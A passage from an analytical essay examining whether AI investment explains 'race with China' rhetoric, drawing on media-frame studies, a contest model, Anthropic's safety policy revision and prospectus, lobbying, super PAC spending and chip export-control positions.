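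The frame's share again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out, ending somewhat higher than in 2012. The apparent surge in its use in 2020 mostly reflected an increase in news about AI. The researchers found 728 uses that year, more than two-fifths of the nine-year total, but these were only 1.3% of the year's articles about AI, compared with about 1.4% over the whole period. Dividing 728 by 1.3% gives roughly 56,000 AI articles in 2020, nearly half of all those in the collection.

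Neither money nor China alone easily explains the peak, which came four years before Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI and two years before China's plan. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign policy writers adopted a harder tone between 2012 and 2015, and that general news outlets then picked it up. They also found that the gold-rush frame did not peak until 2018, which they thought consistent with the growing commercialisation of AI influencing how people talked about it. If commercialisation had driven the competition frame in the same way, that frame would probably have peaked at about the same time.

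I wouldn't put too much weight on the exact year, however.

Relatively few articles mentioned AI in the early years, so a handful of stories could move the percentage. Campaigners against autonomous weapons were also especially active in 2015, when the killer-robots frame peaked. A campaigner who warned of an arms race in AI weapons would have raised the count for both frames while trying to prevent the race.

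The search method also has limits. The researchers counted an article if a term such as "arms race", "rivalry", "battle" or "competition" appeared within twenty characters of a mention of AI. That is only three or four words, so they must have missed many articles that made the comparison at greater length. The search could also pick up an ordinary story about two companies with competing AI products, where the competition has no end point and losing has no grave consequences. The trend in the counts is more reliable than the counts themselves, because the researchers used the same method for every year.

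One detail in their results favours commercial explanations. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was the largest source of the competition frame, with 380 uses. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 509 uses, or about 30% of the total. Much of the apparent race talk by journalists was therefore publicity. But press releases may have made up a similar share of all articles about AI, in which case companies were no more likely than reporters to use the frame.

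### After ChatGPT

CSET's figures stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT and the enormous investments that followed. Studies of the later period examine what people said but don't measure how it changed over time.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for a total of fifteen hours. Leach grouped the testimony into themes, statement by statement, and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

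Only part of AI nationalism is race talk. William Dally of Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", which is clearly race talk. But Rijul Gupta, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying Chinese regulation, which one can do without believing that anyone is in a race. Leach identifies themes but doesn't count them, so the study can't show what proportion of the testimony was about rivalry with China, or whether that proportion was higher than it would have been five years earlier.

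Leach also argues that senators took up AI nationalism after industry witnesses had laid it out, but the examples don't establish this. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons raised his concern about AI that reinforces the Chinese Communist Party's values. Gupta didn't testify until the fifth. Some senators probably already had their own views about China, as Battista did about Japan.

In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) examined 300,000 words about AI from a wider range of speakers: politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Four frames dominated, and two of them, "Journey-Race" and "War", involve competition. This suggests that race framing was widespread well outside the industry by 2024, but this study, too, does not show how the framing changed over time.

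Counts for individual companies are rarer still. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, but there is no comparable figure for OpenAI's earlier submissions or its competitors' submissions. Nobody appears to have published a count of race language in earnings calls or lobbying filings over time. Such counts would be especially useful because companies produce these documents every quarter and address them to the people whose money or votes they want.

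### The dates side by side

| Period | Race talk | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | Feigenbaum and others warn of losing AI to Japan | Companies fund MCC; Congress funds a DARPA programme that spends about $1 billion over a decade |
| 2015 | Competition frame's share of AI news peaks; Altman writes to Musk about Google | Backers pledge $1 billion to OpenAI, most of which never arrives |
| 2017 | Altman tells officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"; fears of a China race spread | OpenAI decides that it needs billions |
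| 2019–2020 | Frame's share is level, at 1.3% of AI news in 2020 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| 2023–2024 | Senators and witnesses invoke American leadership and Chinese values | Microsoft announces a much larger investment in OpenAI |
| 2025 | OpenAI names China more than thirty times in one submission | Four technology companies have about $400 billion in capital spending |

Private investment in AI companies can't be the sole origin of race talk, since people talked about an AI race in 1983 and 2015, before most of that investment existed. The prospect of money is harder to rule out, because Feigenbaum's field needed grants, Cooper wanted a budget, and Altman was looking for backers. This pattern may partly reflect the sources. Histories of funding programmes and exhibits from a lawsuit about a company's finances are bound to include many people asking for money, while researchers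 who talked about a race without seeking funding left fewer records.

Investment could still account for much of the growth in race talk, most simply by increasing the amount of AI coverage. If the share of stories about competition stays the same, readers will then see far more race talk even though writers are no more inclined to use it. CSET's figures up to 2020 fit this pattern. It is unknown whether the share rose after 2022, as the investments became enormous. Repeating the same searches for 2021 to 2026, with press releases counted separately, would be a fairly easy way to find out.

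## How could investment produce race talk?

People described AI as a race long before the largest investments, but investment could still have made such talk more common. Companies may race because the prize is large, and people may then simply be describing that race. Describing AI as a race may also help a company raise money, and investors may favour founders who already believe in the race. Long contracts may make it expensive for a company to admit that it is slowing down. A company may also cite its rivals as a respectable reason for doing something it wanted to do anyway.

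### A prize that rewards speed

Economists often study competition of this kind with a contest model that goes back to Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets the money back, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A company that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

V × x/(x + Y) − x

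Each extra dollar a company spends improves its chances of winning by less than the one before, so it should stop when the next dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. If the prize is worth V, the company spends x, and its rivals spend Y in total, this happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If n identical companies compete, Y = (n − 1)x and each spends V(n − 1)/n².

If four companies compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, each spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth $250 billion on average, so each expects to gain $62.5 billion after subtracting what it spent.

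| Rivals | Prize | Each spends | All spend | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 4 | $1,000 billion | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 5 | $1,000 billion | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 4 | $2,000 billion | $375 billion | $1,500 billion | $125 billion |

Doubling the prize doubles each company's spending. When a fifth company enters, each company spends a little less because its chances are worse, but total spending rises and each company's expected gain falls by more than a third.

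In this model, a company is worse off if it slows down alone but better off if all four companies slow down. If one company halves its spending and the others don't change theirs, its chance of winning drops from 25% to about 14% and its expected gain from $62.5 billion to about $49 billion. If all four halve their spending, each keeps its 25% chance and its expected gain rises to about $156 billion.

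Some of this resembles the AI industry. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's listing documents, links Anthropic's weaker third quarter to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. If that is right, customers reward whoever is ahead. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic was spending almost all its revenue on research and development, compared with up to 15% at Google. An expensive contest would lead to spending like this, although young companies often spend heavily for other reasons.

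The model explains why companies race, but it doesn't by itself explain why they talk about a race. Its equations, and the spending they predict, would be the same if there were no winner and the companies divided a $1,000 billion market in proportion to their spending. Commercial competition can therefore make companies hurry without giving them a reason to describe a finish line.

In the model, companies even have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose excited talk convinced all four companies that the prize was worth $2,000 billion when it was worth half that. Each would spend $375 billion for a one-in-four chance at $1,000 billion, and would expect to lose $125 billion. A company that cared only about the contest would prefer its rivals to think the prize was small.

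But the companies in the model spend their own money, while AI companies mostly need money from outside investors, who want to know why they should invest.

### A reason to pay now

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology help bring it about. Harro van Lente, an early researcher in the field, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough funders and researchers expect a technology to arrive, staying out starts to look negligent. This can happen without anyone lying, and the promise may turn out to be true.

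Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Nobody can check that promise now, so investment can continue, whereas ordinary hype about a particular product fades if the product disappoints. The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain the promise. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it would be worth. The other five are about its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

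The vagueness of the term AGI can be very convenient. The paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI, for their own purposes, as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. It also argues that venture capitalists encourage founders to overpromise, because large promises attract more investors. Talk of an AGI arms race with China then makes developers look like strategic assets and helps justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres.

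This theoretical paper relies on statements its author selected and doesn't compare companies that pitched a race with companies that pitched something else. Some of its claims also need more support. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changing forecasts of AGI "often reflect funding cycles" and competitive pressure, but doesn't match the forecasts to funding dates. Two of the quoted forecasts count against this, because they differ little even though Google bought DeepMind in the years between them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030.

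The paper's claim that AGI has no clear path to profitability has also become less convincing, at least for the companies pursuing it. Investors who paid for a promise about Anthropic's future were also buying a share in a fast-growing business.

Race talk could also supply the urgency that deep hype leaves out. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that an open-ended timetable keeps investors interested for longer, which may explain their patience. But an investor who thinks that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2045 could reasonably wait and see. Waiting becomes riskier if a competitor might get there first and keep the lead.

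Anthropic made almost exactly this argument to investors in 2023, according to a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained that April. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This implied a deadline for investors, who couldn't make up for missing it. The deck is good evidence that Anthropic used race framing to raise money, but weaker evidence that the framing worked, because the same investors could also see how quickly ChatGPT had found customers. Sam Altman had also used race framing in a 2017 pitch to American officials, which apparently raised no money.

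Companies also compete for capital. When Anthropic filed for its listing in June 2026, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two large AI listings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data company PitchBook, has a section called "The IPO race". Investment plainly produced this race talk, which would not exist without the listings. But most of it is ordinary business writing. An analyst can compare two listings this way without having any view about AGI or China, and the loser gets only a lower share price.

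### Bills that arrive anyway

Anthropic would still owe most of its compute commitments if it slowed down. The company warned in its prospectus that missing some of these payments could put it in default on other agreements (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic might then have to repay debts early or lose access to computers.

Announcing a slowdown would hurt a company in this position, because its suppliers and shareholders might take it as a forecast of lower revenue. SAN suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic "slow and too safe" even if Anthropic believed it had made the right decision. Describing the situation as a race avoids this problem, because spending more then looks prudent.

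A company with contracts of this kind can still choose how to use its computers. Anthropic could train new models more slowly and use the spare capacity to serve customers with its existing models. Pacing, which means slowing the improvement of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, would then leave no computers idle. This becomes difficult if competitors keep improving their models and the customers leave. So these contracts make it harder for a company to slow down alone, but they matter much less if everyone slows down.

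Financial commitments explain talk of growth better than talk of a race. A company with large bills to pay has to convince people that its business will do well, but it can do so without mentioning rivals. Most of Anthropic's commitments also date from 2025 and 2026, too late to explain where race talk came from.

Anthropic has discussed slowing down with investors, who might punish it for doing so. In a prospectus passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), the company told them that the regulation it supports could "affect how and when we develop or release new models" and slow its growth. Shareholders who dislike this can sell, but they can't easily replace the management because, as Mowshowitz notes, the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely.

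### Who gets funded

Investors may also select founders who already believe in the race. A founder who thinks AI will transform the economy within five years will probably ask for more money than one who expects it to take fifty, and will have a better answer when investors ask why they should pay now.

Such selection would fit OpenAI's early history, since the founders were already worried about Google when they went looking for donors. But OpenAI's investors and founders are hard to separate. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman has spent more than half his career in venture capital, and that OpenAI's first backers included Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. Musk was also a co-founder. The founders and backers may simply have been people who already agreed with each other and started OpenAI together.

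Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with two partners and a plan to build superintelligence before selling any other product. They promised their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Within three months they had raised $1 billion. So investors were willing to back people who said they were staying out of the commercial race, as long as the potential reward was enormous. But the founders also promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible", which may have reassured anyone worried about rivals.

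That case suggests that investors select mainly for belief in a huge and fairly near prize, and that race talk is a frequent by-product, but one example can't settle this. A proper test would check whether founders whom investors backed had described a race more often, before they were funded, than founders whom investors turned down. If both groups had described a race equally often, selection would explain very little.

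Employees choose companies too, and they may want something different from investors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a recent essay in which Dario Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in that practice. A company that depends on such people has a reason to sound careful as well as fast. This may be why Anthropic talks about racing with more visible reluctance than most, although its founders' beliefs would explain that just as well.

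### Anthropic's safety pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and cited its competitors as a reason. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, described levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

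Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It instead has recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The company gave more than one reason. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI identifies the main justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without removing the danger. According to *The AI Race*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time he doubted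 that it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The contest model supports part of this argument. Suppose again that one of four companies halves its spending, but this time the other three adjust theirs in their own interest. Each raises its spending from $187.5 billion to about $206 billion. Together they offset more than half of the cut, and total spending falls by only about 5%. A company that slowed down alone would therefore slow the whole contest slightly, at considerable cost to itself.

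Anthropic goes further in its policy, claiming that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. That doesn't follow from the model, because it depends on whether the companies that moved ahead would be less careful than Anthropic and whether their extra carelessness would outweigh the small overall slowdown. Both may be true, but a company would say much the same thing whether it believed this or just wanted to keep its customers.

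If a company says competitors keep it from slowing down, one test of that claim is how it responds to rules that would bind everyone. It should welcome them if competitors are the real obstacle, and find some other objection if they are only an excuse. Anthropic told investors that it supports industry-wide standards for AI that accelerates AI development, which suggests that competitors are the real obstacle. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but wants any other pacing measures to apply across the industry.

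This test can't distinguish a company motivated by conscience from one motivated by profit. In the contest model, a company that cares only about money would also welcome a general slowdown, since it would keep the same chance of winning and spend half as much. The test does make it less likely that Anthropic simply wants to go as fast as possible and mentions competitors as an excuse.

The timing is also weak evidence that fundraising influenced the policy revision. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, but it has raised money so often that almost any decision it made in 2026 would have come within a few months of a funding round. Anthropic had also always kept the right to revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Investors who came in before 2026 therefore had little reason to think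 that the pause was unconditional.

In the same essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's record, arguing that it has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. His objection is fair, because if customers and recruits reward responsible behaviour, pausing should have a smaller commercial cost than Anthropic suggested when it argued for dropping its pledge.

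### What the prospectus told investors

Companies choose their words differently when shareholders can sue them. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that talking about existential risk previously had unusually few downsides for Anthropic and even helped distinguish its products. Making the same statements in a prospectus is legally risky, because a company that misleads the people buying its shares can be liable for their losses.

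In the risk section of its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier AI. It also warned that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic said this concern existed both inside and outside the company. It also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

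A week later Anthropic added a more specific warning, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company disclosed that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its own research. It also said it might soon reach the threshold its policy sets for dramatic AI-driven progress, though no existing model had done so. It was considering revising the policy again, this time to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

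Legal liability doesn't make a document neutral. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out but can hardly complain about one it described at length, so lawyers have a strong incentive to include too much. Companies also want to sell their shares. The same Chinese report mentions the sceptical view that predicting self-improving AI is good publicity. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company.

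Warnings about competition are especially weak evidence of race framing, because almost every company that lists its shares includes them in its prospectus. The difference from the 2023 pitch deck is more interesting. In that deck, Anthropic told private investors that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In the prospectus passages that Mills, Nolan and Lansing quote, Anthropic warns that competitors could win customers or benefit from lighter regulation, but it doesn't predict that anyone will win for good. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does claim that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. That still sounds like a race, but Anthropic is now warning investors that it could lose.

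The threat of lawsuits could explain this change, but so could experience, since by late 2026 the models of 2025 and 2026 existed and several companies were still close together. A fairer comparison would use statements from the same months, such as what Anthropic's executives told large investors in private before the listing.

### Would investors rather back a monopoly?

Investors don't usually like close races, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on fundraising. In the contest model, a company with no rivals could collect the $1,000 billion prize for almost nothing, while each of four equal rivals expects to gain $62.5 billion. Thiel, one of OpenAI's early backers, has argued for years that founders should look for monopolies and that "competition is for losers". A founder who reminds investors of several well-funded competitors would seem to be making a poor pitch.

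The 2023 deck suggests how founders get around this. Anthropic told investors that competition would soon stop mattering and that the companies in front would stay there. Investors would have to fund a race now to get a share of something like a monopoly later. This also helps to explain why race talk so often includes a finish line, even though the contest model doesn't have one. If the race never ended, the company in front would have to keep spending for ever.

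The 2026 documents are harder to fit into this answer. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in "pole position" but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. Anthropic's prospectus described strong rivals, customers who could leave quickly and enormous fixed payments. Buyers still valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November. They evidently didn't need even a convincing promise of a monopoly, as long as revenue was growing fast enough. So investors may well prefer monopolies and still put a lot of money into a close race.

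Some investors have reason to prefer a race. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn money from every competitor's spending, and in the contest model total spending rises with each new rival, from $500 billion with two competitors to $800 billion with five. A lone AI company would have little need to hurry and could bargain hard over the price of chips. The chip and cloud companies that bought into Anthropic's listing would therefore benefit as shareholders if it won easily, but would earn more as suppliers if no company did.

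## What do companies ask for when they cite a race with China?

Besides money from investors, AI companies want government contracts, electricity, permission to train on other people's writing and freedom from some kinds of regulation. They have to persuade governments to get these, and they often cite competition with China when they do. If commercial interest explains this rhetoric, each company's version should fit what that company sells and needs.

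Companies have cited a race with China to argue for more military spending, looser regulation, and both tighter and looser export controls, according to Lu's article for Transformer. The article covers the period from China's national AI plan of 2017 to the spring of 2026. It draws heavily on *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), which traced how companies have used the race in this way. The evidence is mostly companies' testimony, advertisements and submissions to government, along with the contracts they won and the campaigns they paid for.

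Every company in the article cited China, so the cases show what companies wanted when they used the argument, but not how often they ask for the same things without it.

The people behind this account also have their own positions. Hashim is Transformer's editor, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race a fiction. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation supports AI safety work, so it has reason to dislike an argument that companies use against safety rules. But Lu discloses this connection and also names Open Philanthropy as a funder of two organisations that encouraged the Biden administration to think in terms of a race to AGI. Someone trying to protect the foundation would probably have left that out.

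### Arguments against regulation

Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook made nearly all its money from advertising that relied on its users' data, so strict privacy rules could have been very expensive for the company.

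A photographer also captured Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing. According to a 2023 analysis by the AI Now Institute, they included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone suggested breaking up Facebook. His use of the China argument against antitrust action was evidently strategic, though he may also have believed it. Two years before the hearing, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. His tone may have changed because Facebook's needs had changed, but China had also published its AI plan in the meantime.

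Other companies took up the antitrust argument. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a white paper that several competition bills would endanger national security. One of its complaints was that the bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Former senior defence officials then made similar points in a letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The companies' money probably helped these officials get their views heard, though it may not have changed what they thought.

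The argument also had a weak factual basis. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up". AI Now points out that the Chinese government soon began tougher antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies.

In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI start-ups, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the veto alone doesn't show that the warning about China persuaded him.

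The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China in 2025 to stop states from writing their own AI laws. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said such laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Kelly later invoked China to defend data centres, on which Meta was spending heavily. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation, Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that Sanders was helping them.

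Companies and their allies have cited China in arguing against antitrust action, privacy law, safety testing and state legislation. Almost any regulation takes a company's time or money, so someone who sincerely feared losing to China might object to all of these. The range of targets doesn't show that companies decide what to oppose first and add China afterwards.

One way to tell these apart is to look for requests that would burden the speaker. A company that feared Chinese spies would steal its models could ask the government to impose strict, expensive security rules on it. None of the requests described so far is of this kind. This favours the cynical reading, although critics of the industry picked the examples.

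### Defence contracts, data centres and copyright

Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. These sums don't show that the warnings worked, since the companies also had products the Pentagon wanted.

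The Pentagon, which buys from these companies, was already worried about China too. Transformer says that defence companies "followed suit" after Zuckerberg, but its next example is Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, who in 2019 warned about China's ambitions and asked technology companies to work with the military. Warning the Pentagon about an enemy is also an ordinary way to sell it weapons, and a contractor would probably do the same to sell tanks instead of AI.

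OpenAI's submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan is more revealing because its requests were so varied. The company promised that American AI "built on democratic principles" would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Among other things, it asked the government to speed up data centre construction, use more AI and relax copyright restrictions on training data. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI said that extending fair use (the American rule that allows some copying without permission) to AI training was a matter of national security.

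OpenAI's request to train on copyrighted material without a licence could be worth a great deal to the company, since the alternative is to pay copyright owners or fight them in court. Chinese developers may well have an advantage if they can train on material that American companies have to license. But OpenAI would benefit from free training data, faster permits for data centres and more government customers even if China had no AI industry, though competition with China gives officials a reason to grant these requests.

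OpenAI's requests also changed. In 2017 Altman asked intelligence officials for billions of dollars. By 2025 investors were supplying the money, and OpenAI wanted things that only a government could provide. It still cited a Chinese rival, though it no longer needed government funding for its research.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Anthropic alone took in about $7.5 million every hour in the third quarter. Lobbying costs these companies so little compared with what they take in that even an argument with a small chance of success would be worth making.

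Election spending was much larger. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile of the network, describes its main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

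The committee and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, a news organisation that covers Washington. By April 2026, the total exceeded $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm, gave $25 million each. Public First, an opposing network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

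The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

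Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. By then, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

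A super PAC can attack a candidate over anything that might cost votes, so the $79 million shouldn't be treated as a budget for race rhetoric. The evidence about Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, is more direct. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that the non-profit was running a secretly funded campaign to promote AI and stoke fear of China, according to People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet and has an interest in publicising such a story. If Lorenz's report is right, investors and executives with a stake in AI companies were secretly paying to spread race rhetoric among the public.

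The elections suggest that the race argument is less useful with voters than with officials. Many voters seemed to care more about data centres near their homes than about China. If companies use race talk only for its effect, they will probably use it less in public campaigns after 2026 but keep using it in Washington.

### Why Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chips

Nvidia and Anthropic both tell Washington that America must stay ahead of China. Nvidia wants fewer limits on chip exports, and Anthropic wants more.

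Nvidia has a clear financial stake in US export controls. It designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, but the United States then required a licence to export it. Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars of inventory as a result, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

David Sacks has made a strategic argument for Nvidia's position. If China can't buy American chips, it will put more effort into making its own, and other countries may eventually buy those too. On this view, it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American hardware.

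The Hudson Institute, a think tank that supports export controls, argues that China is a long way from replacing American chips. It cites estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, less than 3% of the roughly 6.9 million on the American side. The Hudson Institute sells no AI models, so support for controls doesn't have to come from a commercial interest in them. Sacks's argument depends mostly on the next twenty years, and these figures are weaker evidence about that period than about the next few years.

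Anthropic's position is also good for its business. Export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Claude. They may also help Anthropic get chips, because Nvidia can sell the chips it can't sell in China to someone else. But Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips and Nvidia owns some of its shares, so Anthropic takes some risk by publicly arguing for a policy that costs Nvidia billions of dollars.

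| Organisation | Relevant business | Position on chip controls | Does its business predict the position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips worldwide | Against | Yes |
| Oracle | Sells data centre services worldwide | Against the Biden administration's broad limits | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, through a trade association | Build AI models; Amazon and Microsoft also sell cloud computing abroad | Against tightening | Yes for Amazon and Microsoft, but not clearly for Meta |
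| Anthropic | Sells AI models and buys computing | For tightening | Yes, but so do its chief executive's beliefs |
| Hudson Institute | None in AI | For tightening | It has no such business |

Commercial position explains companies' requests fairly well, especially for those that sell hardware or computing abroad. Meta is harder to explain. Like Anthropic, it develops models that compete with Chinese ones and needs large numbers of chips, so one might expect it to favour controls. But a trade association speaks for many members, and Meta may disagree with its position or care more about other issues.

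Amodei's beliefs predict Anthropic's position about as well as money does, since he has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI through the computing power it needs. The Biden administration introduced its main controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before Anthropic had a product for sale, so Anthropic's commercial interests can't explain where the policy came from.

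The timing of Amodei's arguments also suggests that he believes them. He proposed restricting rivals' access to chips in a 2024 essay. The Chinese company DeepSeek didn't alarm American developers until it released its R1 model in January 2025. So Amodei was arguing for controls before Chinese companies were an obvious threat to Anthropic's sales, though he may have expected them to become one.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, called Anthropic's position incoherent. Anthropic wants global governance of AI, which would require China's cooperation, but also wants to deny China advanced chips. Anthropic has also accused Chinese developers of taking its intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The criticism seems too strong, because the United States restricted technology exports to the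 Soviet Union during the Cold War while negotiating arms control with it. Still, the combination suits a leading American company, because export controls hold back its Chinese competitors and a global agreement would restrain everyone else.

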